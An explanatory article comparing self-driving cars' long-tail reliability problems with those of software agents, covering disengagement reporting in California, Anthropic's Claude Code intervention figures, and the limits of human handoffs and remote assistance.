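# Self-driving cars and software agents: where the long-tail analogy holds and where it fails

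## The argument from self-driving cars to software agents

A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and using software tools over several steps. To settle a month of supplier invoices, for example, it may open a mailbox, read the attachments, query the accounts, enter the payments and write to the suppliers whose figures do not match. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called 2025 "the year of AI agents" (Fortune, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, thought a decade was more realistic than a year. He explained why in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, drawing much of his reasoning from self-driving cars.

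Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in an early car from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close to ready. Driverless taxis arrived many years later, and only in limited areas. People who extend this history to software agents expect a similar delay between the impressive demonstration and the dependable product, because in both cases rare situations keep causing failures long after ordinary ones have stopped.

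### Rare cases and nines

Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a car arriving at a stop sign where a person has a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any respectable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may lack this combination, which determines what the car should do. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many such cases. Each is too unlikely to appear in the data, but together they are too frequent to ignore. Engineers call this the long tail.

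Office work has rare cases too. Suppose an agent pays suppliers, and thousands of invoices in a row match their purchase orders exactly. Then a supplier changes its billing system and resends an old invoice under a new number, with nothing on it that looks wrong. A clerk who remembered last month's payment would hold the second invoice and call the supplier, but an agent that checks each invoice only against its purchase order would pay twice.

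People who work on reliability count progress in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% are one, two and three nines. The programming trainer Jason Gorman (2026) points out in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that going from 90% to 99% looks like a gain of nine points but is a tenfold improvement.

A task with several steps needs more nines of reliability at each step. VentureBeat lists seven steps in a typical company workflow: interpreting the request, fetching context, planning, calling tools, validating, formatting and logging. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the workflow succeeds about 93% of the time. If each step succeeds only 90% of the time, the workflow fails more often than it succeeds.

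### Who is in charge of the car

Engineers and regulators have settled terms for who is responsible for a car at a given moment, and most of the comparison with agents depends on these terms. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the software does part of the driving and a human driver supervises it. From Level 3 up, the software does all of the driving while it is switched on, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. A supervised car has a person aboard whose duty is to watch or to take over. A driverless car may carry passengers, but nobody aboard has that duty.

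Companies test their cars with a safety driver, who must be ready to take over at once. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the state's rules for such testing, require this person to sit in the driver's seat, hold the proper licence, and monitor both the road and the automated system. When the safety driver takes over, or the automated mode switches itself off, engineers record a disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* used a narrower definition that covered only failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. California collected yearly counts of these events until 2026.

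Three more terms describe how a driverless car operates without a safety driver. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Remote assistance is help from off-site staff who answer the car's requests without steering it. The California rules distinguish these assistants from remote drivers, who brake and steer in real time. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot or should not continue. The car may pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing or, if it can do nothing better, stop in its own lane.

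All of these apply to the example of the worker with the stop sign. In a supervised test car, the safety driver sees that the software is about to pull away and takes the wheel, and the company logs a disengagement. In a driverless car, the software may send a query to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and replies that the sign is temporary, and the car then continues under its own control. If no answer comes, the car should stay in, or move to, a minimal risk condition. A cautious company may also have excluded roadworks from the operational design domain, in which case the car should have taken another street.

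### Three premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Once a system handles the common cases, rare cases hold most of the failures that remain.
2. Each further nine costs about as much work as the last.
3. Nobody can release the product until it has several nines.

It follows that a demonstration which works 90% of the time stands near the beginning of the work, however finished it looks.

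A calculation by Koopman (2018) shows how much the argument depends on the first premise. A car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles will meet about a thousand in a billion miles of testing. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once in 100 million miles, the testers meet every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If the same failure rate comes from 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 billion miles, almost every surprise in the test is new, and the testers meet only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman warned that a tail made up of so many rare kinds could defeat any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

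The second premise is a practitioner's rule of thumb. Karpathy says that every nine takes the same amount of work, and Gorman says the same of high-integrity software. Karpathy estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, but neither he nor Gorman offers a measurement. Koopman's figures allow a rough check. If all kinds of surprise are equally rare, and one sighting is enough to fix a kind for good, then each tenfold cut in failures takes the same number of test miles, about 2.3 times the average distance between two sightings of one kind. Under these assumptions the rule holds, and each nine takes about 230 million miles for the first car and 230 billion for the second. Real tails mix fairly rare kinds with extremely rare ones. Testing removes the more frequent kinds first, and every nine after that takes more miles than the one before.

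By this reasoning, anyone who fixes failures one kind at a time would be optimistic to expect each additional nine of reliability to take the same amount of work. Koopman adds that a fix may not work, and cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Progress could be faster only if a single improvement removed many kinds of failure at once. Patel and Karpathy disagree about whether general-purpose AI models provide such improvements.

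Regulation of self-driving cars gives the third premise some support. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a fixed order in which companies test with a safety driver, then test without one, then apply to deploy commercially. The rules require 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, as well as a structured safety case. In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), Gus Skorburg observes that Waymo made its cars reliable within a small area before opening the service, whereas AI companies released agents while their reliability still lagged far behind their capabilities.

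Taken literally, the third premise is false of agents, since they have written millions of lines of code without first reaching a fourth nine of reliability. A narrower version is worth defending, that nobody can leave an agent unsupervised on work where failure has serious consequences until it has several nines. Even cars met that standard only with the help of remote assistants, so the several nines describe the car and the assistants together. Koopman argues that companies conceded the point about rare cases when they began to rely on these assistants, and that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without them.

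### The exchange between Karpathy and Patel

Karpathy said the gap between demonstration and product is wide where failure can do serious harm, and that many jobs don't carry this risk. Casual programming, in which someone lets a model write code for fun, is one example. Production software does carry it, because a mistake can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. A car crash can injure or kill, but in software, he said, "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be".

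Patel raised the usual reply, that failures do less harm in software than on the road, and then argued against it. A human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without a mistake would be much harder to release than today's agents. But a coding agent produces output constantly, so it does seven years' worth of work in far less than seven years. If it broke an important system once in that much work, it would do so quite often. Karpathy agreed, and added that driving is one job among thousands, while software engineering has more ways to go wrong.

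This reply is incomplete because "almost unbounded" describes the worst case, and the argument for slow release also depends on how often that case happens and whether anyone can stop it in time. A leak of personal data is close to a crash in this respect, but a faulty report that a colleague reads before it is sent out is not. Karpathy allows for such differences by exempting casual programming.

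Patel next suggested that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and into giving models enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving the car down the road. Agent developers now get these abilities from language models and vision-language models without extra work. Putting an agent to work in a new field would then resemble taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

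Karpathy was only partly persuaded. He granted that general models bring more transferable intelligence than a system built for one purpose, and that the special-purpose system may be harder to build. But he said that language models are still fallible and have many gaps, and he did not believe that they generalise by magic. He also objected to treating the self-driving car as a finished product, because Waymo had few cars, they were not yet economical, and people in remote centres were involved more than passengers might expect. He thought the companies had moved a human out of the passengers' sight more than they had eliminated the driver. He then admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system, so his remarks about it are a well-informed guess, though Koopman's account of remote assistance broadly supports them.

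Two differences remained, and Karpathy largely accepted both. A car must react in a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, which limits the size of the model that drives it. An agent doing office work can usually take longer and use a much larger model. Karpathy thought this roughly right, though he expected some time limits on knowledge work too, once companies have to serve it at scale. Patel's last point was that adding a self-driving taxi means building another car, while running another session of an agent costs little, and its owner can spread the cost of training over all the copies. Karpathy agreed that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world" and said he would expect much faster adoption. He still saw obstacles in law, insurance, public opinion, and whatever turns out to be the office equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on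 a Waymo.

These concessions bear more on how fast agents spread than on how reliable they become. Because software is easy to copy, a company can deploy an agent everywhere within weeks, whether or not it is reliable. Reliability also improved faster than Karpathy had expected. By February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he was saying that coding agents had barely worked before December 2025 and had been reliable since, though he still wanted a person to oversee them. This is one expert's experience with coding, the kind of work in which tests and version histories make errors easiest to find and reverse. It counts against the idea that every kind of agent will need a decade to become reliable, but it doesn't show how reliable an agent is without oversight.

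### Errors that last

The dispute over the cost of failure gets clearer if the accounting follows an error after it happens. The formula below is this reference's own simplification, and the later sections test its parts:

lasting failure rate = f × (1 − c) × (1 − u)

Here f is the share of tasks in which the agent makes an error, c is the share of those errors that a person or an automatic check catches before they take effect, and u is the share of uncaught errors that someone can undo. The lasting failure rate is the share of tasks in which an error is neither caught in time nor undone afterwards. Gorman's model of coding agents similarly combines the chance that a step is free of error with the chance that a check catches an error before it spreads, but it has no term for undoing errors.

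With invented values of f = 10%, c = 80% and u = 90%, the agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks. Checks catch 80 of them, 20 take effect, and people later reverse 18. Two failures last, a rate of 0.2%. The agent's own error rate gives it one nine of reliability, but it has the same rate of lasting failures as an agent that gets 99.8% of its tasks right and has no safeguards. Checks and reversals together add about 1.7 nines without any improvement in the model.

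In the same formula, both safeguards are weaker for a driverless car. Nobody can undo a collision, so u is zero for the failures that matter most. There is no safety driver to raise c, and a remote assistant can help only when there is time. Nearly all of the nines have to come from f, by the slow route that Karpathy describes. A supervised test car falls in between because an alert safety driver provides a high c, which is why a company can put a fairly unreliable car on a public road. The third premise is much weaker for agents if they can keep c and u high, but where they cannot, the analogy with driving fully applies. The formula counts a misspelt name and a leaked database as one failure each, so it does not measure how bad the worst failure is.

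The product can also make the agent look safer than it is. It is exact only if u describes the errors that got past the checks. A company would probably estimate u from all the errors it knows about, which assumes that catching an error and being able to undo it are unrelated. There is good reason to think they are related. A code change that breaks a test is easy both to notice and to reverse. A polite, well-formed email that sends a client's file to the wrong person is a silent error, one that neither the agent nor its checks flag when it happens. Once the recipient has read it, it is also an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can withdraw.

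Suppose that 90 of the same 100 errors are reversible and 10 are not, which matches the u of 90% used above. The checks still catch 80 errors, but they now catch 78 of the 90 reversible ones and only 2 of the 10 irreversible ones. Of the 20 errors that get through, 8 are irreversible. The lasting failure rate is therefore 0.8%, four times the earlier figure, even though the number of errors, the share caught and u are unchanged.

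Karpathy's description of working with agents suggests that the remaining errors tend to be harder to detect. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reported in January 2026 that he found subtle conceptual mistakes had replaced simple syntax mistakes, and that the models would make a wrong assumption and keep building on it without checking. A compiler catches a syntax mistake in seconds, but a wrong assumption can pass every test, and the more code the agent builds on it, the more a person has to undo once someone notices.

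## What disengagement counts measured, and why California dropped them

Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a self-driving car is safe, so people outside the companies turned to disengagements, which happen more often. California required companies to count them from 2014. By 2020, according to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal, the totals were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. For software agents, the natural counterpart is the intervention rate, which is how often humans step in per session, task or hour of an agent's work. It shares most of the weaknesses that led California to drop its count in 2026.

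### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations required every company with a permit to test on public roads, with or without a safety driver, to file a yearly report. The report listed the miles each car had driven itself each month and described the company's disengagements in language a non-technical person could follow. The description covered the kind of road, the weather, any roadworks or collision, and whether the software, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended the automated driving.

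The disengagement counts left out much of the driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists as exclusions private roads, tests in other states, simulation, and systems below SAE Level 3, which a human driver supervises throughout. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements in cars running under a deployment permit, which the state issues for service beyond testing. A robotaxi company could carry passengers under that permit all year without adding any miles to its reported total, while the cars it was still testing stayed in the count. A report of zero disengagements could also reflect very little driving. For 2019, Tesla, which held a testing permit, reported none after making a single 12-mile automated trip around its Palo Alto headquarters.

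The last annual report covered December 2024 to November 2025, when permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles. The figures below, for the robotaxi developers Waymo and Zoox and for Nuro, whose driving system Uber plans to use in robotaxis, come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
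|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published this tally of the state's data while criticising a ballot measure by Uber to limit liability for its cars. It had a reason to show Nuro in a bad light, though its division is correct. The three companies' miles add up to about half of the state's total.

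Chance alone does not explain the gaps between companies. If disengagements happen at random, Zoox's 20 are consistent with a true average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, and the same calculation gives Waymo a range of about 17,000 to 22,000. But the gaps need not reflect how well the cars drive.

### Why the ranking is not a safety ranking

The California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. If the miles between disengagements in the table measured safety, Zoox's cars would be three times as safe as Waymo's and 94 times as safe as Nuro's. Nuro's cars would also have become three times as dangerous within a year, since they averaged 2,044 miles between disengagements in 2024.

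One problem with disengagement counts is that they give every takeover the same weight, though a takeover need not be a near miss. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving consultant Brad Templeton explains that companies train safety drivers to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, so drivers often do so when the car would have coped. During tests the software also switches itself off when one of its many internal checks fails, although other code would usually have dealt with the problem. Waymo replays takeovers in a simulator to see whether the car would have driven on normally, drifted out of its lane with nobody nearby, or hit someone.

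By Templeton's rough figures, Americans have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's 3.3 million test miles would have produced about seven such crashes. Waymo reported 174 disengagements. Unless its cars were about 25 times worse than human drivers, most of those disengagements would not have ended in a police-reported crash.

Companies also choose where they drive. Suppose one car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in a dense city and every 50,000 miles on a motorway. A company that does 90% of its testing in the city will report about 1,100 miles per disengagement. With identical software, a company that does only 10% there will report about 8,500. In 2019, Cruise, then majority-owned by General Motors, did all of its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also used suburbs or freeways. Nuro's decline in 2025 may have a similar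 cause, or its system may have got worse, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

The regulation covered a takeover only if safety required it, so each company had to judge which ones qualified. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old duty much more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies following these different definitions would have filed very different totals for the same driving. Apple went from one mile per disengagement in 2018 to about 118 in 2019, a year in which it also cut its test mileage sharply. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of that change came from better software and how much from changes in what Apple counted or where it drove.

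The most serious fault of disengagement counts is the incentive they create. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and a former head of Google's self-driving team, told reporters in 2020 that when a company or the public judges by disengagement rate, it puts pressure on the safety driver, who may hesitate to take over. At best, the count records the errors the driver catches, f × c, but the dangerous errors are the ones nobody catches, f × (1 − c). Suppose the software makes an error in 10% of trips (f) and the driver catches 80% of those errors (c). In 100 trips, the driver takes over 8 times and misses 2 errors. If the driver becomes reluctant or drowsy and c falls to 40%, there are 4 takeovers and 6 missed errors. The disengagement rate halves, which looks like an improvement, while the number of missed errors triples.

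A low disengagement count can come from a good car or an inattentive driver. A very careful driver raises the count by taking over as a precaution when the car has made no error.

### The companies' complaints and a former operator's account

Claims Journal reported that Waymo and Cruise both rejected the measure, though they were among the leaders in the 2019 figures, with 13,219 and 12,221 miles per disengagement. After the state published the figures, Waymo said the count gave no relevant insight into its system and did not distinguish it from competitors. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, had already called it a myth in a January blog post that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service, and suggested reviewing large volumes of raw video instead. Aurora had already moved most of its effort into simulation, where it ran more than 750,000 tests a day.

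Objections from companies near the top of the table are harder to dismiss than those from companies near the bottom, but all of the companies stood to gain from having no public measure. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous transport, thought some of the objections were valid and others disingenuous, because the companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement, which the rules already required them to do.

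*A secret weapon for self-driving car startups*, a Reuters report of August 2021, gives a reason to doubt the totals. In the Inquirer's copy, a former Waymo operator who had tested cars in San Francisco that year said he had to intervene roughly 30 times a day. Another copy adds that Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in 628,838.5 miles for 2020, or about one every 30,000 miles. By the operator's account, he intervened more often on an ordinary day than Waymo's whole Californian test fleet had officially disengaged in a year.

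Senator Markey's office (2026) compared the two figures in a letter to Waymo and called the explanation for the discrepancy unclear. The letter describes the man as a remote operator, but Reuters describes him as a safety operator in test cars, which makes the comparison with disengagements fairer. The comparison is still loose because the figures come from different years, the operator worked only in San Francisco, and he is a single anonymous source. Part of the gap probably comes from how companies sort takeovers, since a company that replays them in simulation can conclude that safety did not require most of them. But this does not easily explain some of the operator's examples, such as cars that failed to stop fast enough for red lights or for vehicles that braked abruptly in front of them. Taking over in such a case seems to be what the regulation covered, unless the replay showed that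 the car would have stopped in time.

### The measures that replaced the count

In June 2025 SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, encouraged the state to keep publishing disengagements and to add the location of every event, while the industry wanted the state to stop publishing them. In December 2025 California DMV's *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles* announced a draft that no longer included the reports, and the state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026.

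The California DMV says it dropped disengagement counts because it no longer considers them the most meaningful measure of safety performance. It accepted the industry's comment that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially in tests with a safety driver, and that other events are more directly connected to safety. Companies now report those events monthly during testing, after a 120-day transition.

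In tests with a safety driver, the main replacement for disengagements is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company reports one only when the test driver takes over in response to it, and gives the time, coordinates and cause. Precautionary takeovers no longer count. The company still has to judge which takeovers followed a failure, so the problem of definitions is smaller but remains. A car may also misread a worker's hand-held stop sign while every component works as designed. It is unclear whether such a mistake is a malfunction or degradation, and the rare situations in the long tail produce many such mistakes.

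For cars without a driver, companies report immobilisations, in which the car stops and cannot carry on by itself. SFMTA (2025) objected in December that the draft definition might exclude a car waiting for a remote assistant to answer its request for help. Because the draft set no time limit, such a wait could last 10, 20 or 30 minutes and go unreported. The agency also disliked the phrase "in an active travel lane", which left companies to decide when a lane was active.

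Sensors can detect hard braking without any judgement from the driver or the company. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. SFMTA supported the measure as an early sign of crash risk, but noted that sudden braking can reflect either excellent driving or a failure to drive defensively. It asked the state to reconsider the 35-mile-an-hour threshold because more automated driving had taken place in San Francisco than anywhere else in California, and the city has virtually no roads with limits that high.

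Companies must also report miles travelled, crashes, and the notices that police officers issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. They must report system failures, immobilisations and mileage for cars in commercial service too, which the disengagement count left out. The problem of routes remains because the state did not adopt San Francisco's request for mileage by county and large city. Reports of system failures and immobilisations will include coordinates, but without local mileage nobody can calculate a rate for San Francisco and compare it with one for the suburbs.

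### Counting interventions in software agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives detailed figures on software agents from the company's own products. It draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Claude. This sample spans thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers could not link the calls into sessions. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could follow a session from start to finish. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the underlying data. Claude estimated each action's complexity and risk and whether a human was involved, and the researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

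For Claude Code, the closest measure to miles per disengagement is the length of a turn, the time from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Distance is a consistent measure for cars because a mile is the same length whichever software is driving, but the amount of work an agent does in a minute varies. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn and so appears less autonomous, as Anthropic acknowledges.

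Anthropic also counted human interventions in Claude Code. Among its own staff, the average per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, those with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Users also let the agent act without asking for any approval more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of the time among those with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

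Anthropic interprets the fall among its staff as progress, and the rise among experienced users as a sign that they are monitoring actively. Both readings are plausible, and the doubled success rate supports the first, although Claude judged success and the figure covers only the hardest tasks. But if a fall and a rise can both be good news, a change in the count alone does not show whether things have improved. The Decoder summarised the difference between 5% and 9% under a heading that experienced users do not intervene much more often, while Anthropic's heading was that they interrupt more often.

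### The faults of the driving count in the agent figures

Interruptions, like precautionary takeovers, often have nothing to do with an error. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Others came from users who had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%), which is seldom why a safety driver takes over. These categories don't cover every interruption, but corrections were a minority, and some of them supplied what the user had left out of the instructions.

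A developer could apply Waymo's remedy by letting the agent continue from the point of interruption in an isolated copy of the project, to see whether it would have gone wrong. This is easier than simulating traffic when the work consists of files and tests, but it doesn't work when the next step depends on how a supplier would have answered an email.

The choice of tasks affects intervention counts for agents as the choice of routes affects disengagement counts for cars, and in this respect agents are harder to measure. When the longest Claude Code turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, Anthropic guessed that the mix of users and work had changed. The number of users had doubled, and people back from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly limited work. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder jobs. Even the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions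 is per session, and a session can hold one small request or an afternoon's work. If staff had begun to open a new session for every small job, interventions per session would have dropped with no change in the agent.

Human intervention is also measured in three different ways: staff interventions per session, user interruptions per turn, and, in the wider sample, whether a tool call had some form of human involvement. By the last measure, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, they found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. They therefore treat the estimates as upper bounds. These percentages are less comparable with interruptions per turn than Waymo's disengagement totals are with Nuro's.

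Urmson's incentive is weaker here because nobody presses an ordinary user to avoid interrupting an agent, but attention can still lapse. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what the company calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This lowers c in the formula, and interventions fall with it. Interventions can also rise as users gain experience. New users can reject a bad step before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. A user who makes this shift will interrupt more often even if the agent makes exactly as many errors as before.

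This shift probably also depends on the kind of work. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic cautions that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take significant effort. A low intervention rate in those fields could mean that users find few errors or that they have stopped looking for them.

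Customer service has its own version of the disengagement count, the share of cases that an agent closes without a human. Suppose one agent closes 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 70 of them wrong, while a second closes 600 and gets 12 wrong. The first looks better by ten percentage points but leaves almost six times as many customers with a wrong answer. Some of those customers will give up, and a case they abandon may look the same in the log as one the agent solved. The company will find these silent errors only if it checks what happened to the customers in a sample of closed cases.

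## Handing a task over to a human

A handoff is the transfer of a decision or task from a machine to a human, whichever of them starts it. A customer-service agent that cannot close a case passes it to a member of staff, and the customer waits a little longer. Much of the hope that agents will avoid the slow history of self-driving cars depends on such handoffs. A car that gets into trouble at 40 miles an hour needs someone to take the wheel at once, while an agent can stop, send a message and wait. If handoffs really are that easy, they can keep c (the share of errors caught in time) high.

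This argument compares agents with a kind of car that robotaxi companies have largely abandoned. A Waymo has nobody at the wheel to alert, so it sends a question to a person at a screen, much as an agent does. Some failures of that arrangement have now been documented.

### A driver with seconds to react

Google tried having its self-driving cars hand control to the person in the driver's seat, and gave up. It lent the cars to employees for their commutes and filmed them. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, collects the press reports. Employees climbed into the back seat, or out of an open window, while the car was moving, and test drivers dozed off. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, told Reuters that people found it hard to take over because "they have lost contextual awareness". Around 2014 the project turned to a slow car with no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator.

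Better software makes this handoff harder because the human gets less practice. The blog's 2017 example was a car on general sale that was three times as good as Waymo's cars were then. An ordinary owner would have to take over about once every 15,000 miles, or less than once a year and perhaps 50 times in a lifetime. Each time, someone who hardly ever drives would have to handle a situation too complex for the software.

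Even someone who knows about the problem can fail in this way. Raffi Krikorian ran Uber's self-driving division for two years and trained its drivers on when to intervene. He later used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, first on highways and then on local roads. After about three years, the steering wheel jerked one way, then the other, during a turn, and the car slowed unexpectedly. Krikorian took the wheel, and within seconds the car hit a wall. He complained in *The Atlantic* that such systems "make supervision feel pointless". He cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control.

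Paid safety drivers stop paying attention too. There were no injuries during Krikorian's two years at Uber, but in March 2018 one of the company's test cars killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking down at a phone.

The blog's author distinguishes a handoff that the computer starts from one that the human starts, as Krikorian did. He argues that the computer has got something wrong in both cases, so better communication will only pass on wrong information more effectively. That goes too far for cars. A car can correctly detect that dirt is blocking its camera or that it does not recognise a sign, and an early warning of either would help the driver. By Krikorian's account, though, his first sign of trouble was the jerking wheel.

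### Questions to a remote assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They do not watch the cars continuously, and the software may use or reject their advice. The median one-way connection delay was about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The 70 include an American team that handles crashes and other incidents, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team may move a stopped car.

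These figures put an upper limit on how much human help a ride can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week. Even if no assistant sat idle, the average ride would get less than two minutes of attention. Karpathy's impression that the companies had mostly moved the driver out of sight is too strong for Waymo, because nobody can drive 43 cars at once. But two minutes would be enough for ten short questions on every ride, though the actual number of questions could be close to zero.

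The companies will not say where in that range they fall. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven of them in February 2026 and published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. That rate would be the nearest thing to an intervention rate for driverless cars. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars need less help each year or the companies have hired more helpers.

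The inquiry also found that only Waymo used assistants abroad. They made up half of its remote workforce and needed a local driving licence but not an American one. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Markey's staff treat these delays as a safety risk and cite research showing that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They concede that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Delay matters a great deal when an assistant is steering, which Tesla told the inquiry its assistants can do at up to 10 miles an hour. It matters much less when a stationary car waits for a person to look at a picture and answer yes or no, because that probably takes several seconds anyway.

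A case in Austin, Texas, suggests that a wrong answer is more dangerous than a slow one. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

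The Waymo obeyed the law while it waited and broke it after a person gave it a wrong answer. School buses were already a known weakness. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo had issued a recall in December after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The recall was a software update for 3,067 cars, and the incident on 12 January came a month later.

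Every company in the Senate inquiry said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice that would send it into something its sensors detect. This protection is weakest when the car asks for help because it can't work out the answer itself, since it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

Markey's staff ask whether the Austin assistant lacked an American licence or was looking at an out-of-date picture. Neither seems likely from what the NTSB has published. The assistant was in Michigan, and the workers without American licences were abroad. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a picture a few seconds old would probably have shown them too. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Whatever it is, the check introduced an error, whereas in the formula for lasting failures a check can only remove errors. A handoff helps only if the person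 is right more often than the machine would have been alone.

### Why a coding agent stops

The study of Claude Code described in the previous section gives the most detailed record of an agent that stops and asks. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in 500,000 completed turns. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of them, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to ask for a missing password or other access in 12%, and to seek approval before acting in 11%.

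Few of these stops resemble a car needing a human to confirm whether a bus has its signals on. When the agent offers a choice of approaches, it may be able to carry out any of them, and the user is deciding which result to have. When the agent needs a password, only the user can supply it. A more capable model would still need to stop for many of these reasons, so the number of handoffs may not fall as agents improve. By contrast, users most often interrupted to supply context or a correction that the agent had not asked for.

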